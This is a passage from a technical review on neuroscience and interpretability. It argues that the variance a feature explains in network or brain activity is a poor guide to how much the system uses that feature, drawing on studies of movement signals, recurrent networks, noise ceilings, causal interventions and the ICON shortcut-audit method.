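Measures that are sensitive to variance can still be informative. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) compared visual areas between people, using brain scans of them looking at the same photographs. Measures that preserved the distances between inputs or the tuning of individual units distinguished the areas better than measures that allowed a more flexible mapping, and a combination of measures did best. However, strong features alone might distinguish two areas, so this test doesn't show that the measures also capture weaker features.

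### Movement in brain recordings

The strongest signals in a brain may have little to do with the task an experimenter is studying. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall and colleagues (2019) used video and other sensors to track mice as they performed a familiar task. Movements, especially those the task did not require, dominated activity across the cortex. Some of these movements coincided with events in each trial, so averaging over trials did not remove their effect on neural activity. Neurons with similar average activity could reflect very different combinations of movement and decision-making.

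*Movement and Performance Explain Widespread Cortical Activity in a Visual Detection Task* (2020) reports a similar pattern in other mice. A linear model explained 33 to 55% of the variance in recordings from the upper surface of the cortex, and the largest factors were the animal's movements, response and level of arousal.

The share of variance attributed to movement depends on how researchers describe the movement, just as the share for "the hard feature" depended on its definition in the two-question network. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, recorded more than 50,000 neurons in mice that licked left or right depending on a tone, and predicted each neuron's activity from video. Neural networks that used the raw video explained, on average, more than four times as much variance as a regression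 on the positions of the nose, tongue and jaw.

The share of variance that video explained also differed between brain areas. With an intermediate method, which summarised each frame in 16 numbers, it was about 18% in the medulla, which helps control movements of the face and mouth, and 10% in the midbrain. The video did not predict the activity of some neurons with highly reliable responses, and some of these appeared from their activity to represent the tones.

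Movement explains little of the variance in activity in macaque visual cortex. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, recorded 900 units in two macaques. A model that included movement explained 9.8% of the variance in moment-to-moment activity, compared with 9.67% without it. Movement added more than 0.1 percentage points of explained variance for 67% of units when the retinal image was uncontrolled, but for only 5% when the monkeys kept their eyes still and the researchers knew what image was reaching the retina. Much of the apparent movement signal was therefore a response to changes in what the monkeys saw, which is the problem of correlated features from the first section.

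Movement signals can still matter to the brain. An animal has to control its body whether or not the experiment rewards a particular movement, and some areas may use information about movement to interpret what the animal senses. But the mouse recordings show that the strongest signal in an area need not be the one that explains the behaviour under study.

### Behaviour controlled by low-variance activity

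Artificial networks can show how a weak signal might control behaviour in a brain. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, studied *recurrent* networks, whose units feed their activity back to one another over time. At each moment, the output is

z = ρ‖w‖‖x‖,

where x is the vector of activations, w is the vector of readout weights, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. The researchers show that stable activity requires x to be reasonably large. If w is large too, ρ has to be small, or the output would be too strong.

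This gives two kinds of solution. In an *aligned* network, the readout weights are small and point along the largest principal components. In an *oblique* network, they are large and nearly at right angles to those components. Schuessler and colleagues trained networks of both kinds, varying only the size of the initial readout weights between them. One task was to produce an output that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise.

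| Rotation task | Aligned network | Oblique network |
|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 90% of the activation variance | 4 | 5 |
| Output variance recovered from the top two components | 99% | 0.5% |

Recovering more than 90% of the oblique network's output took eight components. Activity along the network's two largest components rotated in the same direction in both conditions, although the outputs rotated in opposite directions. A plot of those two components would therefore have been misleading about how the network produced its output.

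Across five tasks, oblique networks also differed more from one another than aligned networks did, even on a measure unaffected by rotations. When the output depends on only a small part of the activity, the task places few constraints on the rest, so two networks can perform the same task while most of their activity differs.

A large readout weight amplifies noise as well as signal. Schuessler and colleagues found that oblique networks learn to reduce this problem with negative feedback, which makes random fluctuations weaker along the readout direction than along an average one. When the researchers briefly pushed the activity along the readout direction, the output of an oblique network jumped further than that of an aligned one, but then largely recovered. A feature with little variance can therefore be more robust than its variance suggests, if the network also suppresses noise along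 its direction.

This explanation does not carry over to the two-question network, because the oblique solutions depend on recurrent activity and that network has none.

#### Evidence from motor cortex

Schuessler and colleagues applied similar measures to recordings from monkeys. They counted how many principal components were needed to recover the speed and direction of a movement, and divided this by the number needed to explain 90% of the neural variance. A higher ratio means the movement depends more on low-variance components.

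| Recording | Correlation between readout and activity | Ratio of components |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling task, averaged over trials | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Pointing and maze tasks, single trials | 0.13 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Moving a cursor through a brain-computer interface | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.06 in the two largest data sets |

The theory would predict this order. In the brain-computer interface, recorded activity moves the cursor directly, and the experimenters had typically chosen readout weights along the largest components. In the other tasks, the monkey's own nervous system determined the readout, and the movement depended more on smaller components. In earlier recordings from the cycling task, the largest components also rotated in the same direction while muscle activity rotated in opposite directions, as in the oblique network.

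However, the evidence for hidden signals is weaker here than in the simulations. All the ratios are below 1, so the components that held 90% of the neural variance were more than enough to recover the movement. In the simulated oblique network, the ratio was 8/5, or 1.6. The cycling recordings were averaged over trials, while the others were single trials, which could account for some of the difference. Outside the brain-computer interface, the researchers had to estimate the readout weights by regression, so they do not know whether the brain uses those directions.

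#### Signals that other areas receive

Some strong activity in one brain area may not affect other areas. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, describe a common method for finding a *communication subspace*, the set of directions in one area that predict activity in another. They call the remaining directions "private dimensions" because, in the model, activity along them does not affect the other area.

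The method fits a linear prediction of the second area's activity from the first area's, then keeps only the few patterns that account for most of the predicted variance. It does not favour directions just because they have high variance in the first area, but it can still miss a signal that causes only small changes in the second area. It is also correlational, so two areas may appear to communicate because both receive input from a third.

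#### Low-variance activity and noise

Much of the low-variance activity in visual areas responds reliably to what a person sees. In *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025) analysed brain scans of eight people who saw thousands of photographs up to three times each. They used a form of PCA that finds directions in the responses to one showing and measures only the variance that recurs in another. In most of the areas they studied, the variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n.

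Under this rule, variance falls slowly enough for small components to add up. With 1,000 components, the top ten would hold 39% of the repeatable variance, the next 90 would hold 30%, and the other 900 would hold 31%. Ghosh and colleagues associate the large components with coarse distinctions, such as between indoor and outdoor scenes, and the small ones with finer distinctions, such as between individual faces. Discarding small components as noise could therefore remove real information about the image, though the brain does not necessarily use all of its repeatable activity.

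The rule did not hold in some higher visual areas. It also stopped holding in artificial networks after Ghosh and colleagues trained them further on a specific recognition task. How variance is distributed may therefore depend on what an area or network does.

### Predicting brain activity from models

Besides RSA, researchers often use regression to test a model of the brain. They fit a linear map from the model's activations to brain responses for some inputs, then measure how much of the variance in responses to new inputs the map predicts.

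Suppose a brain area has noiseless responses (3a, b), where a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A model that computes only a would predict 90% of the variance, and a model that computes only b would predict 10%. Models with activations (3a, b) and (a, 3b) would both predict 100%, because the regression can rescale their features. With enough data and no penalty on the regression weights, each feature contributes to the score in proportion to its variance in the brain, regardless of its variance in the model.

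This could help explain why, in a large study by Conwell and colleagues that Lampinen and colleagues cite, very different kinds of models predicted brain activity about equally well, even when RSA showed differences between them. The models may compute similar features but give them different amounts of variance, which would lower their similarity under RSA without much effect on the regression scores. Or all the models may share a few easy or common features that also dominate the brain's responses.

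In the second case, a high score would be a modest achievement. If a brain divided its variance between two features as the two-question network does, capturing the hard feature in addition to the easy one would raise a model's score by only five percentage points. Lampinen and colleagues present this as speculation, since nobody knows whether brains have the same bias. Brains learn by different rules and have to save energy, both of which could change how they divide their variance.

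### Noise ceilings

Brain recordings contain noise that no model can predict, so researchers often compare a model's score with a *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best possible score. One common method estimates the ceiling using recordings from other people or animals. If one person's brain activity predicts 40% of the variance in another's, researchers treat 40% as the ceiling, and a model that reaches it appears to explain all the predictable variance.

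Lampinen and colleagues point out that this method can count useful signals as noise. If two brains compute the same feature in different ways, the activity of one may not fully predict the activity of the other, even if the recordings contain no noise.

The hand-built XOR networks show how far off the ceiling can be. If we treat the two networks as two individuals, the activity of network 1 predicts only the third of network 2's variance that reflects XOR, because network 1 lacks the information behind the rest. The ceiling is therefore 33%, even though there is no noise. No linear readout can get XOR from the copying network, but that network predicts the other two-thirds of the variance and so scores 67%, twice the supposed maximum.

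The part that the two individuals do not share has no effect on the answer in this small example, but it might in a brain. Lampinen and colleagues cite work on language by Tuckute and colleagues, in which people shared a few dimensions of brain activity, but most of the variance that was reliable within each person lay outside those dimensions. Some of that variance could reflect parts of language processing that people's brains encode differently.

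A ceiling based on repeated measurements of the same person avoids this problem because it includes any response that repeats whenever the input does. The ceiling would be 100% for either XOR network. But it would still exclude signals that vary between repetitions. For example, an animal does not make the same movements each time it sees the same image, and Musall and colleagues found that individual movements accounted for some of the trial-to-trial fluctuations that researchers often treat as noise.

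### Driving a model with brain activity

A different test asks whether brain activity can do the work of a model's own activations. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, argue that regression and RSA measure the variance that a brain and a model share, whether or not it matters for the task. Their alternative has three steps:

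1. Learn a linear map from the activity of a brain region to the activations of one layer in a model.
2. For a new image, replace that layer's activations with the mapped brain activity.
3. Run the model's remaining layers and check whether the output is right.

The map can amplify a weak signal in the brain enough for the model to use it. The final score depends on the model's answers, not on the fraction of variance explained. In the earlier example, a brain area with noiseless responses (3a, b) could drive a model's answers about a and b equally well. In a real recording, the map would amplify the noise along with the signal, so a weak signal could still fail the test.

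Sexton and Love compared VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects, with two sets of human brain scans and one set of macaque recordings. Earlier studies based on shared variance had matched early visual areas with early layers and late areas with late layers. Sexton and Love found the same pattern when they applied a standard analysis to the macaque data. But when they fed brain activity into the model, activity from every region drove object recognition best through the later layers, even activity from the primary visual cortex, the first visual area in the cortex.

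They suggest that later areas send information about objects back to earlier ones, where this information makes up only a small part of the total variance. The timing of the macaque signals supports this. In raw firing rates, activity in V4 (an intermediate visual area) initially predicted later activity in the inferotemporal cortex (a late area). But for the activity that could drive the model, the inferotemporal cortex initially predicted later activity in V4.

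Sexton and Love report that the later layers of VGG-16 tend to remove added noise rather than amplify it, and that early layers work well when the substituted activity comes from an image instead of a brain. Both findings weigh against the objection that early layers are at a disadvantage because errors introduced there pass through more of the model.

The test's main limit is that it detects only signals that help the chosen model with its own task. VGG-16 names objects, so a signal about where an object is moving, or whether it is dangerous, would have little effect on the score. Sexton and Love accept that understanding a region will require several tasks. The map and the rest of the model also work together like an elaborate probe, so a successful substitution shows that the information is available in a region, but not that the brain uses it there.

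### Features with equal roles in a brain

Unlike the two-question experiment, none of these brain studies compared features with equal roles. Movements and decisions have different uses, and so do coarse and fine distinctions between images. A difference in how much variance they explain could therefore reflect a difference in how much the brain uses them.

In MST, a visual area of the monkey brain, more neurons prefer expanding patterns of motion, like those seen when moving forward, than contracting ones. Bakhtiari (2024) describes experiments in which people had to tell noisy versions of the two patterns apart and tended to answer "contracting". The proposed explanation is that people rely mostly on neurons that prefer expansion and interpret a weak response from them as contraction. Bakhtiari found a similar bias in a classifier trained on an artificial network's activations. The classifier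 learned from reliable features, and when both features became unreliable, it tended to answer as if the dominant one were absent.

The two patterns have matching roles in the laboratory task but not in everyday life, where people move forward far more often than backward. The evidence also combines data on monkeys' neurons with data on human behaviour, and it is about how many neurons prefer each pattern, not how much variance each pattern explains.

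To match the two-question experiment more closely, researchers could train animals to report an easy and a hard feature of the same stimuli, using similar responses for both. The features would have to be independent and equally common, and the animals equally accurate on both. Researchers could then compare how much variance each feature explains in a brain area close to the response, and disturb activity there to check that the animals' answers depend on it. The result might differ from that in artificial networks because neurons are noisy and their activity uses energy. Under those conditions, the simple calculation in the theory section favours equal variance for equally important features.

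## What it can mean to say that a network "mainly represents" something

Researchers often sum up an analysis by saying that a layer or a brain area "mainly represents" some feature. When the evidence is variance, the argument behind the claim runs as follows:

1. The feature explains most of the variance in the activations.
2. The more variance a feature explains, the more important it is to the network.
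3. The network therefore mainly represents, or mainly computes, that feature.

The opening premise is a measurement of one layer on one set of inputs. If the feature explains more than 50% of the activation variance there, no independent feature, known or unknown, can explain a larger share.

The weak point is the assumption that features explaining more variance are more important, which Lampinen and colleagues call a "linking assumption". It cannot hold in general, because the networks with activations (3a, b) and (a, 3b) from the theory section have identical outputs, yet it would rank a and b in opposite orders in them. Defining importance as variance would make the assumption true, but the conclusion would then only restate the measurement.

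The conclusion also generalizes from one layer to the whole network. In Pythia-160M, one component dominated the middle layers but had almost disappeared by the readout, so the same argument would lead to different conclusions depending on the layer.

### Four readings of the claim

"Mainly represents" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence. Some of them lead to different conclusions about the two-question network.

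| What the claim could mean | Evidence for it | Verdict in the two-question network |
|---|---|---|
| The feature explains the most variance | A regression from the feature to the activations | The easy feature, by a factor of ten |
| The feature is the easiest to decode | The accuracy of a linear probe | A tie, since a probe can recover both perfectly |
| The feature has the largest effect on the outputs | Changing the activations and observing the outputs | A tie for changes of the usual size, and the hard feature for pushes of equal length |
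| The feature accounts for most of the task | Accuracy when the network has only that feature | A tie, since each feature answers one of the two questions |

Only the reading based on variance clearly favours the easy feature. Adding noise to the activations would probably make the easy feature easier to decode, too. Which feature matters more for the task depends on how often each question comes up. If users asked the easy question nine times out of ten, the easy feature would account for 90% of the correct answers without any change to the network. If "mainly computes" refers to the feature that takes the most computation, the answer is surely the hard feature, because the network only has to copy the easy one from its input.

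The readings can also lead to different conclusions in language models. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that chose directions by how sensitive the model was to them. The best 16 of these captured a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance in the model's vectors for concepts, but in interventions this small part had the larger effect on the tested task.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether two things occur together. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing one thing changes another. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether a different activation would have changed the answer to one particular prompt. Evidence from one rung does not support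 a claim on a higher one. Variance shares and probe accuracies are associations, while pushing activations along a direction is an intervention.

According to Joshi and colleagues, if activations in one layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request, this supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not the claim that the model represents refusal there. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without any causal meaning. They do not conclude that the findings themselves are unreliable.

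### What counts as a representation

Some of the disagreement is about the word "represents". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish three ways in which researchers use it:

- **Information:** an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on. In this sense, your heart rate represents how excited you are.
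- **Usability:** the state also has to carry information that is relevant to a goal, in a format that a later stage could read. The retina's signals contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple linear readout cannot extract it.
- **Use:** the state has to affect later processing or behaviour.

In the first sense, the activations that predict refusal do represent it, so Joshi and colleagues' objection applies only to people who use the word in a stronger sense. Baker and colleagues don't rank the three senses, because each suits different research. They place linear decoding and RSA under usability, and interventions under use. When they informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some said they thought about representation in a stricter sense than they used in print, and nobody reported the reverse.

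Many philosophers require that the network use the information, and they add a further condition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases three criteria from Harding (2023): the activations carry information about a property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The last criterion distinguishes a representation from a mere effect. In the two-question network, pushing the activations along the hard feature's direction makes the network output odd parity for a string whose parity is even. The activations then misrepresent the input, because they have the effect that normally goes with odd parity. The same is true of the easy feature, so both features meet all three criteria.

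*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that if a simple causal model describes what a network computes, and a pattern in the network plays the causal role of one of the model's variables, then the pattern has the same content as that variable. The obvious causal model for the two-question network has one variable for each answer, and nothing in it corresponds to variance.

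Lampinen and colleagues (2025) adopt a more pragmatic standard, taken from the philosopher Rosa Cao and others. A pattern of activity counts as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected content from it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. Both features pass this test too. None of these standards defines what it means to represent one feature *more* than another. They support the claim that the network represents both features, but "mainly" has no meaning until someone chooses one of the readings above.

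### A method that defines importance as variance

Some researchers still assume that variance measures importance. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept's importance in a layer as the share of the layer's variance that it explains. The method is meant to catch medical models that rely on shortcuts, such as a skin-cancer classifier that responds to surgical skin markings or a brain-scan classifier that responds to the patient's sex.

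Auditors often train a separate linear probe for each suspect concept. This causes false alarms, because a concept that is correlated with the diagnosis in the audit data can be decodable even if the model does not rely on it. ICON instead analyses all the concepts together, along with the outcome that the model predicts:

1. It rescales every unit and every concept to a variance of 1.
2. It finds the combination of concepts and the direction in the activations that vary together most strongly, subtracts them, and repeats the search. This procedure is called *partial least squares*.
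3. It divides the variance along each direction among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight in the combination. Any variance that two concepts share goes to the one with the larger weight.

ICON then reports the remaining variance as unexplained.

ICON does reduce false alarms. Rane and colleagues trained ten classifiers after inserting a microscope-lens artefact into between 0 and 90% of the melanoma images in a training set. As the artefact became more common, the accuracy the classifiers gained from it rose to 7 percentage points, and its share of the explained variance at the output rose from about 0 to 43%. They also audited a classifier trained without the artefact. Even when the artefact had a correlation of 0.94 with melanoma in the audit images, ICON gave it a share of less than 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's score for it reached 12% of the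 total for all concepts.

ICON identified sex as a shortcut in a model that predicted binge drinking from brain scans. Rane and colleagues then trained a new model on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. The new model's accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 60.0% for the original and 50% for guessing, which supports ICON's finding.

These results come mainly from the output or the layer just before it. At the output, the variance that a concept explains is how much the output varies with the concept, so variance is a reasonable measure of effect, although correlation need not mean causation. This justification does not apply to earlier layers, because the weights that follow can amplify or remove any direction.

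Rane and colleagues did test earlier layers in a simulation with 100 concepts. ICON's error in the last hidden layer was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods, on a scale from 0 (exact match) to 1 (complete disagreement). But they defined a concept's true importance as the share of the layer's variance that changes when someone changes the concept. The simulation shows that ICON estimates these shares well when concepts are correlated, but not whether the shares measure how much the network uses a concept. Of the 15 concepts with nonzero importance by this definition, 13 affected the images but had no influence on the outcome the models were learning to predict.

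#### When the ranking would mislead

Rescaling the units fixes the simplest problem, so ICON would treat the networks with activations (3a, b) and (a, 3b) identically and give each feature 50%. Rescaling would not help if the features occupied different numbers of units. If nine units held copies of a, one unit held b, and the network output both features perfectly, ICON would assign 90% of the importance to a and 10% to b. With more than a hundred copies of a, it could omit b, because it stops once a new direction adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

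The two-question network is similar, since most of its units respond to the easy feature. ICON would probably rank the easy feature far above parity in the penultimate layer and give the two similar shares at the outputs. Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept's share from layer to layer. Someone who did this for the two-question network might conclude that it computes parity in the last step, but that step only applies a linear readout to an answer the network has already computed.

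The rule for shared variance also has a drawback, because it can understate a feature's importance. For example, a model might use both real signs of a disease and a scanner artefact that usually accompanies the disease. If the diagnosis has the larger weight, the rule assigns it the variance it shares with the artefact, and the artefact looks less important than it is. The rule therefore produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and in a safety audit a miss may be the worse mistake.

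A network may also use a concept that explains only a tiny share of the variance. In a model that estimated people's age from brain scans, the date of the scan explained 0.4% of the variance in the predictions, and reaction time and alcohol use explained about 0.1% each. A separate statistical test found that the predictions depended on all three, even after allowing for age and the other concepts it examined. ICON had ranked these three highest after age, so its order was right in this case.

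Rane and colleagues describe ICON as observational and recommend running targeted tests on the concepts it picks out. These tests help catch false positives, but nobody would run one on a concept whose share was too small to notice.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

One objection to the sceptical view is that networks use high-variance features too, and Lampinen and colleagues agree that they do. Anyone who concludes from a plot of the first two components that the two-question network uses the easy feature is right. Similarly, a network that computes both features resembles one that computes only the easy feature partly because both compute the easy feature. The mistake is to conclude from the plot or the resemblance that the network mainly or only uses the easy feature.

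This defence works for the networks in the controlled experiments, but not everywhere. In layer 10 of GPT-2, for example, the largest component affected predictions at later positions less than much smaller ones did. A large share of variance is therefore a good reason to test whether the network uses a feature, but isn't enough to show that it does.

A stronger objection is that variance affects how much noise a feature can withstand and which features later classifiers learn to rely on. Someone who wants to know which answers will fail first in a noisy network has good reason to measure it. If differences in variance have real causes and effects, calling them a "bias" seems to suggest an error where there is none.

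In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues sympathize with this objection but reply, as mentioned earlier, that the differences bias what observers conclude. Joshi and colleagues borrow a term from statistics that makes this reply easier to assess. An *estimand* is the quantity a researcher wants to know, and an estimate can be biased only in relation to it. The regression's R² has no particular bias towards easy features as an estimate of how much variance a feature explains, but it is biased towards them as an estimate of how much the network uses a feature.

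The reply therefore works against anyone who infers how much a network uses a feature from the variance it explains, but not against someone who measures variance to predict robustness to noise. It also defends less than the original paper claimed. According to the 2024 abstract, representations are biased by "extraneous properties" of features, such as their complexity. This is a claim about networks, and pointing to observers' mistakes does not establish it.

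Whether complexity is extraneous depends on what counts as a feature's role. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level) from the steps it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level) and the physical form those steps take (the implementational level). Lampinen and colleagues treat complexity as a matter of the steps, so on their view the two features have the same computational role. They do not think dividing the levels differently would fundamentally change their results or the implications.

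The measurements would stay the same, but the interpretation would be weakened more than they acknowledge, because a difference in variance is much less surprising between features with different roles. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on where the line is drawn, though. Training the hard feature first changed the two features' shares of the variance, although the features were as difficult as before and the networks gave the same answers. The networks with activations (3a, b) and (a, 3b) also carry out the same steps and differ only in the size of the numbers.

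### Checking that nothing is missing

Interventions still test only the candidates that researchers already have, so changing the vocabulary does not solve the problem of completeness. Lampinen and colleagues note that some candidates come from ideas about how the task should be solved rather than from variance-based analyses, but researchers can miss features this way too. Joshi and colleagues describe a related error, in which a researcher finds *a* mechanism that can produce a behaviour and reports it as *the* mechanism.

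Hu and colleagues give an example from the motor cortex of mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts what the movement will be. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the wait. Silencing both sides showed that either half could preserve the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one would not have established.

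In outline, the behaviour-first remedy that Lampinen and colleagues recommend has four steps:

1. list everything the system does
2. change the activations for each known feature and record which behaviours change
3. treat any behaviour that no known feature controls as a sign that something is missing
4. search for the activations that carry that behaviour

The advantage is that researchers can use the behaviour to decide what to look for, so they can notice a feature even if it explains only a small share of the variance.

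In the two-question network, the list has two entries, and a researcher can prove that it is complete for the penultimate layer because each answer depends on only one weighted sum of that layer's units. If both sums stay fixed, changing the layer cannot affect the answers.

There is no such proof for systems with open-ended outputs. At each step, GPT-2 scores about 50,000 possible tokens using a vector with 768 dimensions, so changing the vector in any direction can affect some score. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens, too many to check, so researchers have to group outputs into kinds of behaviour, such as answering questions about dates. They can then miss a feature that matters only within one of those groups.

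The grouping also affects what counts as relevant. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to navigate the maze, but it may matter if the task is to find food, because it may show where the rat could climb out. Even when a behaviour is well understood, it may not be clear what the activity represents. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and helps the frog catch prey, but they still disagree about whether the activity represents food or small moving objects.

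A behaviour may also depend on several features, and because of causal preemption, a strong intervention on one can hide the effects of the others. A complementary test is to preserve the known features and scramble everything else. If any answers change, the known features are incomplete, although the test doesn't identify what is missing. It can also miss features that matter only on inputs it doesn't include. The simplified bracket models described earlier reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar patterns but lacked something the original needed for new ones.

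ICON's unexplained share is a weaker warning of the same kind. In the brain-age model, 30 concepts and age together left about 22% of the variance in the predictions unexplained. Rane and colleagues point out that this remainder could come from missing concepts or from concepts that the model encodes nonlinearly. In a hidden layer, the unexplained share can also rise too little to reveal that a concept is missing. Leaving parity out of an analysis of the two-question network's penultimate layer would add only about five percentage points.

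For brains, the difficulty is also practical. Sexton and Love fed brain activity into an artificial network, which tests whether the network can use signals from the brain. Lampinen and colleagues observe that testing whether a model has captured everything the brain uses would require the opposite experiment, replacing the brain's activity with the model's, which is usually impossible.

Hu and colleagues recommend a more gradual approach, in which each result can change what researchers study next. For example, if the effect of a single unit turns out to depend on a larger group, researchers study the group next. They also advise researchers to predict, before an intervention, which later quantities it should change and which it should leave alone. A failed prediction then suggests where to look for a missing feature.

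Even a complete account of current behaviour would leave out activity that matters only for later learning. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means. The memory has little effect on what the person does until they learn the language. Similarly, a feature may have no effect on any of a network's current outputs, yet a classifier trained on the same network's activations could depend on it.
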